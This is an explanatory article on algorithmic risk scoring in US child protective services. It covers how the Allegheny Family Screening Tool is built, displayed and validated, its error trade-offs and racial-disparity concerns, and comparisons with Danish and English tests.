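# Algorithmic risk scoring in child protective services

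## How agencies decide which reports to investigate

Algorithmic risk scoring in child protective services uses statistical models to estimate, from government records, how likely a child is to come to harm or enter foster care. Such a model, usually called a predictive risk model, produces a risk score that staff see before they decide what to do about a case. In several American tools, the score is a number from 1 to 20. The best-studied example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. Allegheny County claims on its official web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, to have been the first to use a tool of this kind in child welfare.

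Agencies have tried risk scores at several points in a case. Most of the debate is about their use after someone reports a concern about a child, when the agency must decide whether to send an investigator to the home.

### From the hotline to foster care

States run child protection in the United States, and some delegate the work to counties. A case begins with a referral, which is a report to the agency that someone may be abusing or neglecting a child. State laws require teachers, police officers, doctors and many others who work with children to report suspected abuse or neglect. In fiscal 2023, professionals made 70.9 percent of the referrals that agencies accepted, according to the Children's Bureau's annual federal count, *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025). Police and school staff made more than half of the professionals' referrals (Child Trends, *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies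 for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*).

A call screener writes down the allegation, looks up the family's history and decides, often with a supervisor, whether to screen the referral in, which sends an investigator, or screen it out. Screeners reject some referrals because the caller describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect, gives too little information, or has a problem that belongs to another agency. They have no choice but to screen others in. For example, Allegheny County investigates every call that alleges physical or sexual abuse, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported. Screeners use their judgment for the rest, such as a call about a filthy or unsafe home, and often have little information.

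Pennsylvania sorts its referrals into abuse and neglect. In 2024, it had 176,496 neglect referrals and 41,070 abuse referrals. Federal statistics exclude the neglect referrals, and therefore most of the referrals that screeners handle in Pennsylvania, the Allegheny tool's home state.

Agencies received about 4,365,000 referrals in the year to September 30, 2024, or 59.3 for every 1,000 children, according to the newest edition of the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment* series, published in January 2026. They screened in 47.1 percent of these, a little over two million. The referral total is an estimate because a few states do not supply full counts of what they screen out. States also count different things. Vermont, where the same hotline takes calls about truancy and delinquency, recorded 169.1 referrals per 1,000 children, while Hawaii recorded 19.2. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child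 Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a post on a blog whose author thinks agencies now intervene too little, compares the Bureau's figures with those of earlier years.

Agencies screened in 57.6 percent of referrals in 2017 and a smaller share every year since. Some states attribute the decline to centralized and more consistent screening. Child Welfare Monitor suggests that others may have chosen to intervene less.

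After the agency screens in a referral, an investigator visits the home, talks to the child and the parents, and decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. Some families instead receive an "alternative response", in which a worker assesses the family and offers help but makes no finding. Among the children who received either kind of response in fiscal 2024, 15.8 percent were confirmed as victims, 13.9 percent went through alternative response, and 56.2 percent had allegations that the agency did not substantiate. Most of the rest were not the subject of any allegation, such as siblings in states that look at every child in a family.

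There were 532,228 confirmed victims, or 7.2 per 1,000 children. The rate fell 3 percent from the year before (Finkelhor, Saito and Jones, 2026). About two-thirds of the maltreatment was neglect (Child Welfare League of America, 2026).

Whether an agency counts a child as a "confirmed victim" depends on local rules as well as on what happened in the home. New Jersey confirms 1.2 victims per 1,000 children and Maine 15.4, but hardly anyone believes that children in Maine suffer more than ten times as much maltreatment. Texas recently narrowed its definition of neglect, and New York raised its standard of proof. Child Welfare Monitor cites research in which a hotline report predicted later reports almost as well as a confirmed finding did. No database holds the true list of maltreated children, so anyone who builds a model has to choose a proxy outcome, a recorded event such as a later removal,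 and predict that instead of the harm itself.

After an investigation, the agency can close the matter, refer the family to services, or open a case and supervise the family. In fiscal 2024, 296,738 confirmed victims received services. The most serious step is removal, which means taking the child from home and placing them in foster care. A judge must approve removal, either beforehand or, in an emergency, soon afterwards.

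### The two errors

A screener can err by leaving a child in danger or by sending an investigator to a family that did not need one. The first error is the one the public hears about. If the agency screens out a true allegation, the harm may continue until somebody calls again, and in the worst cases the child dies. The National Criminal Justice Training Center, drawing on the federal report, gives an estimate of 1,770 deaths from abuse and neglect in 2024. The figure is uncertain because states change how they count such deaths. It also includes children whom no one had ever reported, so better screening could have prevented at most that many deaths, and probably far fewer.

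The second error, investigating a family needlessly, rarely reaches the news. An investigator questions the parents, inspects bedrooms and kitchen cupboards, and may interview the child alone or look for marks on the child's body. The parents know that the visit could end in their child's removal. The record often stays on file and can count against the family at the next call, because earlier investigations are a standard item on risk checklists. In New York City, the agency investigates nearly half of all Black children before they turn eighteen, and Black children are six times as likely as white children to be investigated, according to Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (2025). A needless investigation also takes hours that an investigator could have spent on a child in danger.

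Investigations of the 56.2 percent of children with unsubstantiated allegations were not all needless. Some of the allegations were true but could not be proved, and some visits led to help that the family wanted. Nobody has a reliable national count of needless investigations or of true allegations that went unsubstantiated.

### Judgment and checklists before machine learning

The oldest method is unaided judgment. Allegheny County used no structured risk assessment before it introduced its predictive model, according to the county's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*. Screeners read the allegation and the file, then decided whether to investigate.

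By then, other agencies had adopted two kinds of checklist. With a consensus checklist, the worker rates the family on signs of danger that a panel of experts has agreed on, then forms an overall judgment. An actuarial checklist assigns a fixed number of points to each fact that researchers found was associated with further maltreatment in past cases.

The best-known American system is Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of forms for successive decisions in a case. Its hotline form is mostly a set of rules. Kentucky uses one, and the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* (2026) describes its steps: pre-screening, automatic screen-outs, the allegations, a preliminary decision, consultation, a final decision, and a required response time. Staff use the form to check an allegation against the agency's criteria, not to predict what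 will happen to the child. The common criticisms the commission lists include that the process does not link repeated reports on the same child and does not distinguish neglect from poverty.

The forecast comes later, in SDM's actuarial risk assessment, which a worker fills in around the end of an investigation. Each risk factor adds points. With invented values, an earlier investigation might add one point, a child under two another, and a parent's current drug problem two more. The worker totals the points for neglect and abuse separately, and cut-offs convert each total into a risk level from low to very high. The family is assigned the higher level unless someone makes an override, a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. The agency uses the final level to help decide whether to open a case.

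In 2000, Christopher Baird and Dennis Wagner compared an actuarial checklist with two consensus ones and found that the actuarial one better separated families who went on to further maltreatment from those who did not. The result deserves some caution because both men worked for the organization that had developed the actuarial tool, but it fits a long line of research in medicine and criminal justice in which simple point scales beat expert impressions. Still, doing better than a consensus list is a modest achievement. The federal Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) calls the manual tools slow, open to human error and influence, and of "minimal predictive accuracy". The brief promotes their replacement, and its summary gives no figures for the claim. The point about influence is easy to believe, since a worker who has already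 decided that a family is dangerous can see which answers will raise the total.

Most agencies still use scoring forms. Nextgov's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) describes workers going through a standard set of weighted questions. A predictive risk model replaces the form with records the agency already holds, so it can produce a forecast soon after the call and before anyone has visited the home. The first version of Allegheny County's model used more than 100 variables. The disadvantage is that a parent's lawyer cannot check the arithmetic in a model of that size, as they can with a one-page point scale.

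### How to measure a forecast

Almost every dispute about these tools depends on a few statistical measures, which a small example with invented numbers can define. Suppose a county scores 100 referred children, sorts them into three bands by score, and records which of them enter foster care within two years.

| Score band | Children | Entered foster care | Did not | Share who entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
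| High | 20 | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| Middle | 30 | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| Low | 50 | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| All | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The base rate is the share of the whole group in which the outcome occurs, here 10 percent. Suppose the county flags the high band. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged children who later have the outcome, 6 of 20, or 30 percent. The false positive rate is the share of children without the outcome whom the county flagged, 14 of 90, or about 16 percent. The false negative rate is the share of children with the outcome whom the county did not flag, 4 of 10, or 40 percent.

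The tool flags 16 percent of the children who stay out of foster care, and 70 percent of its flags are wrong. Both figures count the same 14 children, and they are easy to confuse. A defender of the tool can truthfully cite the first, and a critic the second. Overall accuracy is less useful than either, because the tool is right about 82 children in 100, while a tool that flagged nobody would be right about 90.

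The county can also lower the threshold and flag the middle band. It would then miss one child instead of four, but it would flag 41 children who would never have entered care, and the positive predictive value would drop to 18 percent. The choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, so statistics alone can't settle it.

The AUC measures how well the tool ranks children, whatever the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen child who entered foster care has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. Each of the six high-band children who entered care outranks 76 of the children who did not and ties with 14, which counts for 83 points. Each of the three in the middle band counts for 62.5, and the one in the low band for 24.5. The total is 710 out of 900, or about 0.79. Guessing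 would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. A tool can have an AUC this high even when most of the children it flags do not enter care, as with 14 of the 20 in the high band here.

A risk score is calibrated across groups if children with the same score have the same observed outcome rate in every group. Suppose ten Black and ten white children score in the high band. If three children in each group enter foster care, the band is calibrated. If five of the white children and only one of the Black children do, the same score exaggerates the risk for Black children.

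The rarer an outcome is, the smaller the share of a tool's flags that are correct. If the two error rates stay the same but the outcome happens to 10 children in 1,000, the tool catches six of them and wrongly flags about 154 others, so fewer than 4 in 100 flags are correct. Child deaths are much rarer than that, which is one reason developers tend to build these models to predict more common events.

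### From New Zealand to the federal pilots

The modern tools go back to New Zealand, where in 2012 a team under the economist Rhema Vaithianathan built a model that estimated how likely young children in families on public benefits were to have confirmed maltreatment by age five. New Zealand never put it into routine use. Vaithianathan later helped lead the work in Allegheny, which started its tool in August 2016. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) describes two years of exploration before that start.

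Los Angeles County began testing a different system, AURA, in 2014 and dropped it three years later, according to StateScoop's *Won't somebody think of the children*. The county tried again in 2021 with a model that alerts supervisors to high-risk investigations already under way. New York City has scored cases since 2018 and now runs six algorithms, according to Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing*, a hostile account. Safe and Stable Futures, a group that campaigns for such tools, says they have also been adopted in Northampton County, Pennsylvania; in Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer counties, Colorado; and, most recently, across Idaho.

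The ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) is still the usual source for a national count. It drew on news stories, agency reports and public records, and found that agencies in at least 26 states and the District of Columbia had considered predictive tools and that jurisdictions in at least 11 states were using them. The survey covered uses beyond hotline screening. In August 2026, StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reported that "only a handful" of agencies had adopted the technology. That is a reporter's description, not a survey result, but it is a reason not to assume that the number has risen sharply since 2021.

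The number of agencies that use algorithms to score hotline calls may soon rise. The Administration for Children and Families is giving roughly $600,000 each to eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation for three-year pilots planned to start on September 30, 2026. Some of the ten will score hotline calls, and others will work on foster placements or cutting paperwork. States without a grant can still claim federal money for half of their qualifying costs.

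## How the Allegheny score is built and shown

Allegheny County has given technical assistance to other agencies considering a predictive risk model, so the design of its own tool may matter outside the county. To calculate the score, software gathers the county's records on everyone named in a referral, and a regression model uses them to estimate a probability for each child. The software then converts the probabilities into ranks from 1 to 20. The screener sees the highest rank in the household or, for some referrals, a label with no number.

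### The contract and the developers

The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) asked for proposals in 2014, with support from the Richard King Mellon Foundation, to make better use of the records it already held. It received 15, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). In fall 2014, the county gave the contract to a team under Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The other developers were Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California, Irene de Haan of the University of Auckland, Marianne Bitler of the University of California, Irvine, and two of Vaithianathan's colleagues, Tim Maloney and Nan Jiang. In mid-2015, the project settled on hotline screening as the most promising use of a model and the easiest to put into practice.

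The first version and its two outside evaluations cost about $1.2 million. Vaithianathan's university received half a million dollars of that for designing the model, and the consultancy Deloitte received $280,000 for the technology.

Eileen Gambrill of Berkeley and Tim Dare of the University of Auckland reviewed the ethics of the project before its launch and approved it. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* lists both as members of the consortium that submitted the winning proposal, so they were hardly independent of the developers. Allegheny County's current web page still calls their review independent.

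### The linked records

The score depends on the county's Data Warehouse, a database that links a person's records across public agencies. In 2017, it held more than 640 million records from 29 programs on about a million people, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported. The county has 1.2 million residents, but the people in the database presumably include some who have moved away or died. The records cover child welfare, mental health, drug and alcohol treatment, juvenile justice, jail, public benefits and the largest local school districts.

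Screeners could search the warehouse before the score was introduced, and the county required them to review relevant records. They rarely had time to read everything about every parent, sibling and other adult at the address, and the county could not make them weigh it consistently. A father's recent arrest might influence one decision and go unread in the next. The developers wanted the model to apply the same weights to the same records every time.

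A screener now records the allegation, adds the other people in the household, checks their names against the warehouse, and generates the score with a click. The software calculates a separate set of variables for each child. Many of these variables describe other people, whom the software sorts into roles such as parent, alleged perpetrator, or another child in the home. One adult can have several roles.

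Allegheny County published the full list of variables for the second version of the model in April 2019. These are some of them:

| Kind of record | Examples |
|---|---|
| Child welfare history | Referrals in the past 90 or 365 days; earlier case openings; recent time in foster care |
| The current call | Type of allegation; number of alleged perpetrators; whether the call came in the morning |
| Jail | Months in the county jail over the past one or three years; whether the person was ever there |
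| Juvenile probation | Whether the child, a parent or the alleged perpetrator was ever on probation |
| Behavioral health | Whether a parent or alleged perpetrator has any record of treatment |
| Birth record | Parents' ages; mother's education and marital status; smoking before pregnancy; who paid for the delivery |
| Poverty | Whether a poverty rate, presumably the neighborhood's, falls in a given band |

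The county publishes the variables but releases the weights only on request. A parent can learn from the published list that the hour of the call affects the score, but not whether a morning call raises or lowers it.

The score's data sources have changed between versions. The first version drew on public benefit records such as food stamps and cash assistance. The second dropped them because the data had changed since the developers built the original model. It also dropped most of the behavioral health variables after changes in how diagnoses were classified, and it added birth records and the type of allegation. Information about poverty remained, since one birth record variable is whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the delivery. A later version restored specific mental health diagnoses, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, an ACLU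 audit of the tool.

The county left race out of the model because including it did not make the score more accurate, but acknowledges that other variables, such as criminal history, are correlated with race. Leaving race out does not make scores equal across racial groups, so audits have to test for differences.

The records also have gaps. The behavioral health data come from publicly funded services, so a parent who pays for therapy privately probably doesn't appear in them. Software matches records that seem to belong to the same person, but it misses some matches, and the score then omits whatever is in the unmatched record. In 2019, DHS told the public that an unfounded report left the system after a year and 120 days and that the algorithm could no longer access it. That may no longer be true of every report, because a 2018 change in state law lets counties keep records in their own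 databases after the state has deleted them. Staff do not use a score if the county has nothing beyond details such as age and address for anyone on the referral.

### What the model predicts

The current model estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal within two years of the referral if the county screens the referral in. The county's web page describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood of "harm within two years". Removal is an imperfect proxy for harm because some children suffer harm without entering foster care, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home.

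DHS defends using removal as the outcome the model predicts by pointing out that a judge decides, with lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. It says this makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency. The argument has some merit, since a caseworker's suspicion alone is not enough to remove a child. But judges rule only on families the agency brings to court, so the agency's choices still affect which children count as positive cases.

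The first version also had a second model, which estimated the chance that someone would refer the child again within two years if the county screened out the first referral. Both models scored each child, and the screener saw the highest score on the referral. If an older child scored 12 for removal and 15 for another referral, and a younger child scored 7 and 11, the screener saw 15.

The developers dropped this second model from the next version for several reasons. Parents in a custody dispute may repeatedly call the hotline about each other, which produced high scores with little connection to serious maltreatment. Referral is also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicted referrals over-represented Black children. Screeners were less convinced that its high-scoring calls warranted investigation. When the developers compared scores with hospital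 records of injuries, the second model added nothing to the first.

### Training on past referrals

To build the second version, the developers extracted 82,211 records of referrals made between April 2010 and July 2014. Each record covered one child on one referral, so some of the 46,507 children appeared more than once. They tracked outcomes until July 2016, which gave even the latest referrals a full two years of follow-up.

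The developers trained the model on only the 45,801 records that screeners had screened in. This suits a model that predicts what would happen after an investigation, because nobody observed that outcome for the other children. But it also means the training data cover only families whom earlier screeners thought worth investigating, while the county applies the model to everyone who is referred. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels.

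The developers used about 70 percent of the records to fit the model and kept the other 30 percent for testing. They put all the children on a referral in the same part. Siblings share parents and much of their history, so the test is too easy if one is in the training data and another is in the test data. For the first version, the developers had kept each child in one part but had sometimes separated siblings, which they later admitted had inflated its reported accuracy.

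### The regression and the LASSO

DHS describes the first version as a logistic regression, although the 2017 report labels its tables as results of probit regressions, a close relative. A logistic regression gives each variable a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \cdots + \beta_k x_{ik})}}$$

Here *p* is the estimated probability for child *i*, each *x* is a variable, each β is its weight, and β₀ is a constant that sets the starting level. Suppose, with invented weights, that the constant is −3, each referral in the past year adds 0.4, and a parent's jail record adds 0.5. A child with two referrals in the past year and a parent who has been in jail has a total of −1.7 and a probability of about 15 percent. Without the jail record, the total is −2.2 and the probability is about 10 percent.

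The developers had roughly 800 variables available for the first version. They set the threshold for keeping a variable by trial and error and called it "rather arbitrary" in a footnote. The ACLU sees this as a sign that policy choices were treated as technical ones.

For the second version, the developers compared an ordinary logistic regression with several alternatives. These included the LASSO, a form of regression that selects variables as it fits their weights, and two methods that combine hundreds of decision trees, random forests and XGBoost. All three ranked children about equally well, and better than the ordinary regression did. The developers chose the LASSO partly because a single set of weights is easier to install and debug than hundreds of linked trees.

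The LASSO uses the same equation for the probability but a different rule for finding the weights. It chooses the values of β that make this expression as small as possible:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}|\beta_j|$$

In the first part, *n* is the number of records and *y* is 1 if a child was removed and 0 if not. This part is small when the model gives high probabilities to children who were removed and low ones to children who were not. Ordinary logistic regression minimizes only this part. The second part, the penalty, is a number, λ, times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights except the constant β₀.

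The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Moving a weight away from zero adds λ to the expression per unit of distance, even for tiny moves. If a variable improves the fit by less than that, the expression is smallest when its weight is zero, and the variable drops out. A penalty on the squares of the weights would shrink them but leave nearly all the variables in the model, because the square of a tiny number is almost zero.

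A larger λ leaves fewer variables. To choose λ, the developers divided the training records into ten parts. For each of a series of values, they fitted the model on nine parts and measured its AUC on the tenth, repeating this until each part had served once as the test. According to the ACLU, they chose the largest value whose average AUC was within one standard error of the best. This made the model simpler with a statistically trivial loss of accuracy.

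The developers started with 451 candidate variables, and the LASSO kept 126. Some of the other 325 may still be related to removal. When several variables carry much the same information, a LASSO may keep one and discard the others because of small chance differences in the data.

### From a probability to one score

Screeners see a score from 1 to 20, never the predicted probability behind it. To set the scores, the developers sorted the child-referral records by predicted probability and divided them into 20 groups of equal size. A score of 20 means that a child's predicted probability is in the top 5 percent, and a score of 10 means that it is just below the median.

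The score is therefore a rank, though it is easy to misread as a probability. In the second version's test data, about 55 percent of the records with a score of 20 ended in removal, so a 20 does not mean that removal is nearly certain. A child with a score of 10 is also not half as likely to enter foster care as a child with a 20. The comparison group is old, too. The ACLU found that, for a call in 2021, the top 5 percent still meant the top 5 percent of referrals from 2010 to 2014.

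The software scores every child in the household, including those not alleged to be victims, and uses the highest score for the whole referral. The county chose to score every child because its staff already had to assess all the children on a referral and did not apply the "victim" label consistently. In a home where a parent's drug use affects three children, a screener might mark one of them or all three as victims.

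Using the highest score among the children on a referral makes high scores more common, especially for large families. The scale is set so that 15 percent of child records score 18 to 20. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a referral with three children would have a 39 percent chance of including at least one score that high. The real chance is lower because siblings share so many records, but it still rises with the number of children. When the second version was introduced, 24 percent of referrals met the high-risk rule. The ACLU objects that the method makes a family "risky by association".

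### Where the score counts

The score guides decisions only on neglect referrals. Pennsylvania law requires the county to start investigating every abuse referral within 24 hours. Abuse referrals, which include some cases of severe neglect, made up 17 percent of the county's reports in 2015. The software also scores these referrals, but the scores do not affect the decision (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, 2026).

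For a neglect referral, the screener must generate the score before making a final decision. Screeners cannot change the score, though they can report one that looks wrong. When the county introduced the tool, they could also order a field screen instead of immediately investigating or closing the matter. This was a visit to check on the children before deciding whether a full investigation was necessary. County rules required a field screen in some situations regardless of the score, such as when the allegation involved a child of three or younger.

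Allegheny County DHS (2024) states that once a referral is screened in, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. Screeners work in a central office and most investigators work in regional ones, so the two groups have little contact. This separation keeps a high score from directly influencing the person who decides whether to seek removal. The score can still affect removals indirectly, because it changes which families investigators visit.

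### The high-risk and low-risk protocols

At both ends of the scale, the county attaches a default decision to the score. It calls these defaults protocols and has changed them several times:

| Period | Default to investigate | Default to screen out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Score of 18 or more, known as "mandatory screen-in" | None |
| November 2018 to October 2019 | Score of 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or younger | Score of 10 or less, with all children at least 12 |
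| From October 2019; still current in April 2024 | Score of 18 or more, with a child under 16 | Score of 12 or less, with all children at least 7 |

The documents differ on some details. In 2019, the county's definition of the high-risk protocol included 16-year-olds, but the on-screen message referred to children "Under Age 16". Rittenhouse and colleagues give the first low-risk cut-off as below 11 in their text, which matches the county's figure, but as below 10 in a note.

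Under the high-risk protocol, the software selects "screen in" and a supervisor has to override it to prevent an investigation. The 2019 rules required a written justification for the override. The low-risk protocol selects "screen out" but is weaker, since Rittenhouse and colleagues report that staff can still investigate without a supervisor's approval. According to DHS, supervisors override the defaults "regularly".

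At first, the low-risk protocol applied to only 4 percent of referrals, because few families had both low scores and no child under 12. Lowering the age limit to seven and raising the score limit to 12 made many more families eligible. In 2019, 72 percent of referrals fell under neither protocol. For these, the screener had full discretion and saw the score on a horizontal bar that ran from green at 1 to red at 20.

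When a referral falls under either protocol, the screener sees its label but not its numeric score. The screener cannot tell whether a high-risk family scored 18 or 20, or which child produced the score.

### One family, several displays

The ACLU gives the example of a referral with three children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The alleged victim is the five-year-old. The same three predictions could reach the screener in several ways:

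| Display rule | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| Each child separately | 5, 10 and 18 | None |
| Alleged victim only | 5 | None |
| Highest score, with no protocol | 18 | None |
| The county's protocol | "High-Risk Protocol", no number | Investigate |

If the screener saw only the victim's score, this would look like a low-risk call. If the screener saw each child's score, it would be clear that the high score is the teenager's, who might have a history that the younger children do not share. Under the county's rule, the whole family is high-risk, and the screener cannot see that two of the three children, including the one the caller was worried about, are in the lower half of the scale.

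The county's rule is still defensible, because an investigator who visits the home will assess all three children, and a serious danger to the eldest is a reason to go even if the caller mentioned only the youngest. However, the label doesn't show which child is at risk.

Small changes to the family would change what the screener sees. If the 15-year-old scored 17 instead of 18, no protocol would apply, and the screener would see a 17 and decide freely. If the 15-year-old were not in the household, the highest score would be 10. That is low enough for the low-risk protocol, but the five-year-old is too young for it, so the screener would see a 10. If that younger child were seven, the same scores would produce the low-risk label under the October 2019 rules, but not under the earlier rules, which required every child to be at least 12.

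One child can also meet the age condition while another meets the score condition. If the eldest were 17 instead of 15, the family would still be classified as high-risk, because the 17-year-old's score would count and the younger children would meet the age condition.

### Which version is in use in 2026

*Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* dates the first version from August 2016 to November 2018 and the second from December 2018. Rittenhouse and colleagues date the switch to the LASSO to November 2018. They also report an update in January 2019, when the available data changed, and a third version, V3, in July 2019.

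The ACLU numbers the models differently. In July 2021, the county gave it the weights then in use and three months of operating data from early that year. The ACLU calls this model V2.1 and uses V3 for the model running when it wrote its audit in 2023. But the county had already been using V3 for well over a year by early 2021, according to the dates in Rittenhouse and colleagues. The ACLU's V2.1 may therefore be the county's V3, and the ACLU's V3 a later revision. Neither source reconciles the two sets of numbers, so a finding about "V3" is ambiguous without a date.

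The county is most likely using V3, by its own numbering, with the score thresholds it described as current in 2024. Its web page still described the tool as in use in September 2026 but gave no version number. The best evidence for the version is the paper by Rittenhouse and colleagues, accepted by its journal in May 2026, which calls V3 the most recent "as of this writing". Coauthors Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool and still work with the county, so they should know. But the study dates back to at least 2023, and the phrase may have survived from an earlier draft.

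## Tests on past records: how well the scores predict

The easiest way to check a risk score is to try it on families whose later history is already on file. Developers take several years of old referrals and use most of them to fit the model. They score the rest using only what the agency knew on the day of each call, then look up which of those children entered foster care. Because nobody acts on the scores, the test puts no family at risk, but it also can't show what screeners would do with them.

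To test a model, developers can hold back referrals at random or hold back the most recent ones. Using the most recent ones is a stricter test, because an agency will use the model on future calls, and calls change over time. At the end of 2014, for example, Pennsylvania required more kinds of people to report suspected maltreatment, and referrals rose. Allegheny County's developers had fitted their model to calls from before the change. The main tests in Allegheny and Denmark held back referrals at random, so they measure how well a model predicts in the period its data came from.

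### The Allegheny test and its correction

*Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* reported an AUC of 0.76 for the first version in predicting removal within two years. It also reported that an experimental random forest reached 0.88. The developers estimated that if the county flagged the riskiest quarter of children, the random forest would identify 77 percent of those who later entered foster care, and the regression 58 percent. They recommended adding a random forest flag to the tool.

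Most of that advantage disappeared within a year. Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening decisions*, reported two mistakes in the original test. The group included the tool's lead developers, who were correcting their own work.

The first mistake was to split some siblings between the training and test data, which gave the model information about some of the test outcomes during training. By this account, the same child could also appear in both sets through different calls, although the county's methodology for the second version contradicts this.

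The developers also chose the model's 71 variables using all the records, including the ones they later used for testing, so a variable that fitted the test records by chance was more likely to end up in the model.

In the corrected test, no child or referral appeared in both the training and test records. There were 32,086 training records and 14,417 test records, all from referrals that the county had screened in. The table shows the results when each model flags the riskiest quarter. "Copy of the first version" is a rebuilt model whose variables came only from the training records.

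| Model | AUC | Flagged among children who entered care | Flagged among children who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all variables | 0.70 | 49% | 21% |
| Copy of the first version | 0.74 | 54% | 20% |
| Support vector machine | 0.77 | 57% | 20% |
| Random forest | 0.77 | 58% | 20% |
| XGBoost | 0.80 | 61% | 19% |

The random forest fell from 0.88 to 0.77, a much larger drop than the regression's. This is probably because hundreds of trees can identify a particular family from its combination of records, so a sibling in the training data improves their predictions more than those of a formula with 71 weights.

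About 13 percent of the children whom the county screened in entered foster care within two years, or 130 in every 1,000. The copy of the first version would flag about 70 of those 130, along with 174 children who don't enter care. XGBoost would flag 79 who enter care and 165 who don't. With either model, about seven in ten flags are wrong. These figures are averages over all children; the audits of disparities examine whether accuracy differs between groups.

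Whether an AUC of 0.74 is useful depends on what the agency would do otherwise. The 2017 county report compared the model with simple rules that any screener could apply. One rule selects every referral that includes someone with at least two other referrals in the past year. That covers 21 percent of referrals, and 15 percent of the children on them entered care within two years. Among the 21 percent of referrals that the model scored highest, 27 percent of the children did. Another rule selects families with a child under seven and a referral in the past year. The model's lead over that rule was wider, with 31 percent of children entering care against 14 percent. Both methods were tested on the same families, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But the developers made it before they found their mistakes, so the true margin is probably smaller.

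### Danish national records

Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (2024). They began with all 195,639 referrals that Danish agencies received between April 2016 and December 2017. They then dropped unborn children, people over 17 and children missing from the registers, which left 173,044 referrals. They held back 52,649 of these for testing and kept each mother's children together in either the training set or the test set, which avoids the problem with siblings.

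Their models predicted removal within four months, the time that Danish law gives an agency to investigate. XGBoost did best, with an AUC of 0.873. It used the national registers, which cover matters such as parents' income, education and criminal records. Danish caseworkers are not allowed to look at much of this, so the researchers also fitted the models to only the data that caseworkers can legally use, which gave an AUC of 0.859.

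A far smaller model, a LASSO with only seven variables, did nearly as well, with an AUC of about 0.82. Six of the seven variables describe the agency's earlier dealings with the child: referrals, preventive services and removals. Large linked databases may therefore add less than one would expect given their cost and intrusiveness. The exception was children the agency had never dealt with, for whom the full registers raised the best AUC from 0.859 to 0.903.

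Rosholm and colleagues also tried to measure how often caseworkers missed a child in danger. They took the referrals after which the agency did nothing for four months. In 15.2 percent of them, the agency intervened during the following eight months, and the researchers count these as errors. They write in their introduction that more than 60 percent of these errors had scores in the top fifth, but their table of results supports that figure only for the cases that ended in removal. Most of the later interventions were preventive services, and only about 30 percent of all the errors had scores in the top fifth, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

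A later intervention is also weak evidence of an earlier error, since a family's circumstances can get worse in eight months. The researchers did not try the model on live cases, and Danish agencies were not using one.

### The English pilots

The research centre What Works for Children's Social Care worked with four English local authorities to build models of eight outcomes, according to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children’s services* (2021). Each model dealt with a point at which a social worker decides whether and how much to intervene, and predicted whether the case would later escalate. The researchers set a threshold for success in advance. In September 2020, after 18 months of work, they reported that none of the models could accurately predict whether the risks to children would escalate, according to Khub's *What Works for Children’s Social Care (WWCSC) report* (2020).

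*Bad decisions*, a page from the campaign group Rights for Children, reports that the best model missed four in five of the children in danger and raised a false alarm for three in five of those thought not to need help. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the model flagged 60 percent of the safe children and only 20 percent of those in danger, which is far worse than picking names at random. The second figure more plausibly means that three in five of the flags were wrong.

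If so, the best English model was right about two in five of the children it flagged, slightly better than the three in ten for the Allegheny models. It missed many more children, as models that flag fewer children usually do. The English work was therefore judged a failure and the American work a success partly because the teams applied different standards.

Michael Sanders, the centre's director and a co-author of the study, told Community Care (*‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*) that anyone who claims such models work should now publish how effective they are. The Allegheny correction supports his position, because outsiders would not have known about the inflated figures if the developers had kept their tests private. ADCS, the association of England's directors of children's services, replied that the study had not examined whether these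 methods could ever work.

### Why AUCs from different places can't be ranked

An AUC depends on the records as well as the model, so the Danish model's 0.87 doesn't show that it is better than the best Allegheny model, at 0.80. The Danish test included all kinds of referrals, while the Allegheny test included only those that screeners had chosen to investigate. Screeners had already removed many of the calls that sounded harmless, which are the easiest to rank below calls about a child in danger.

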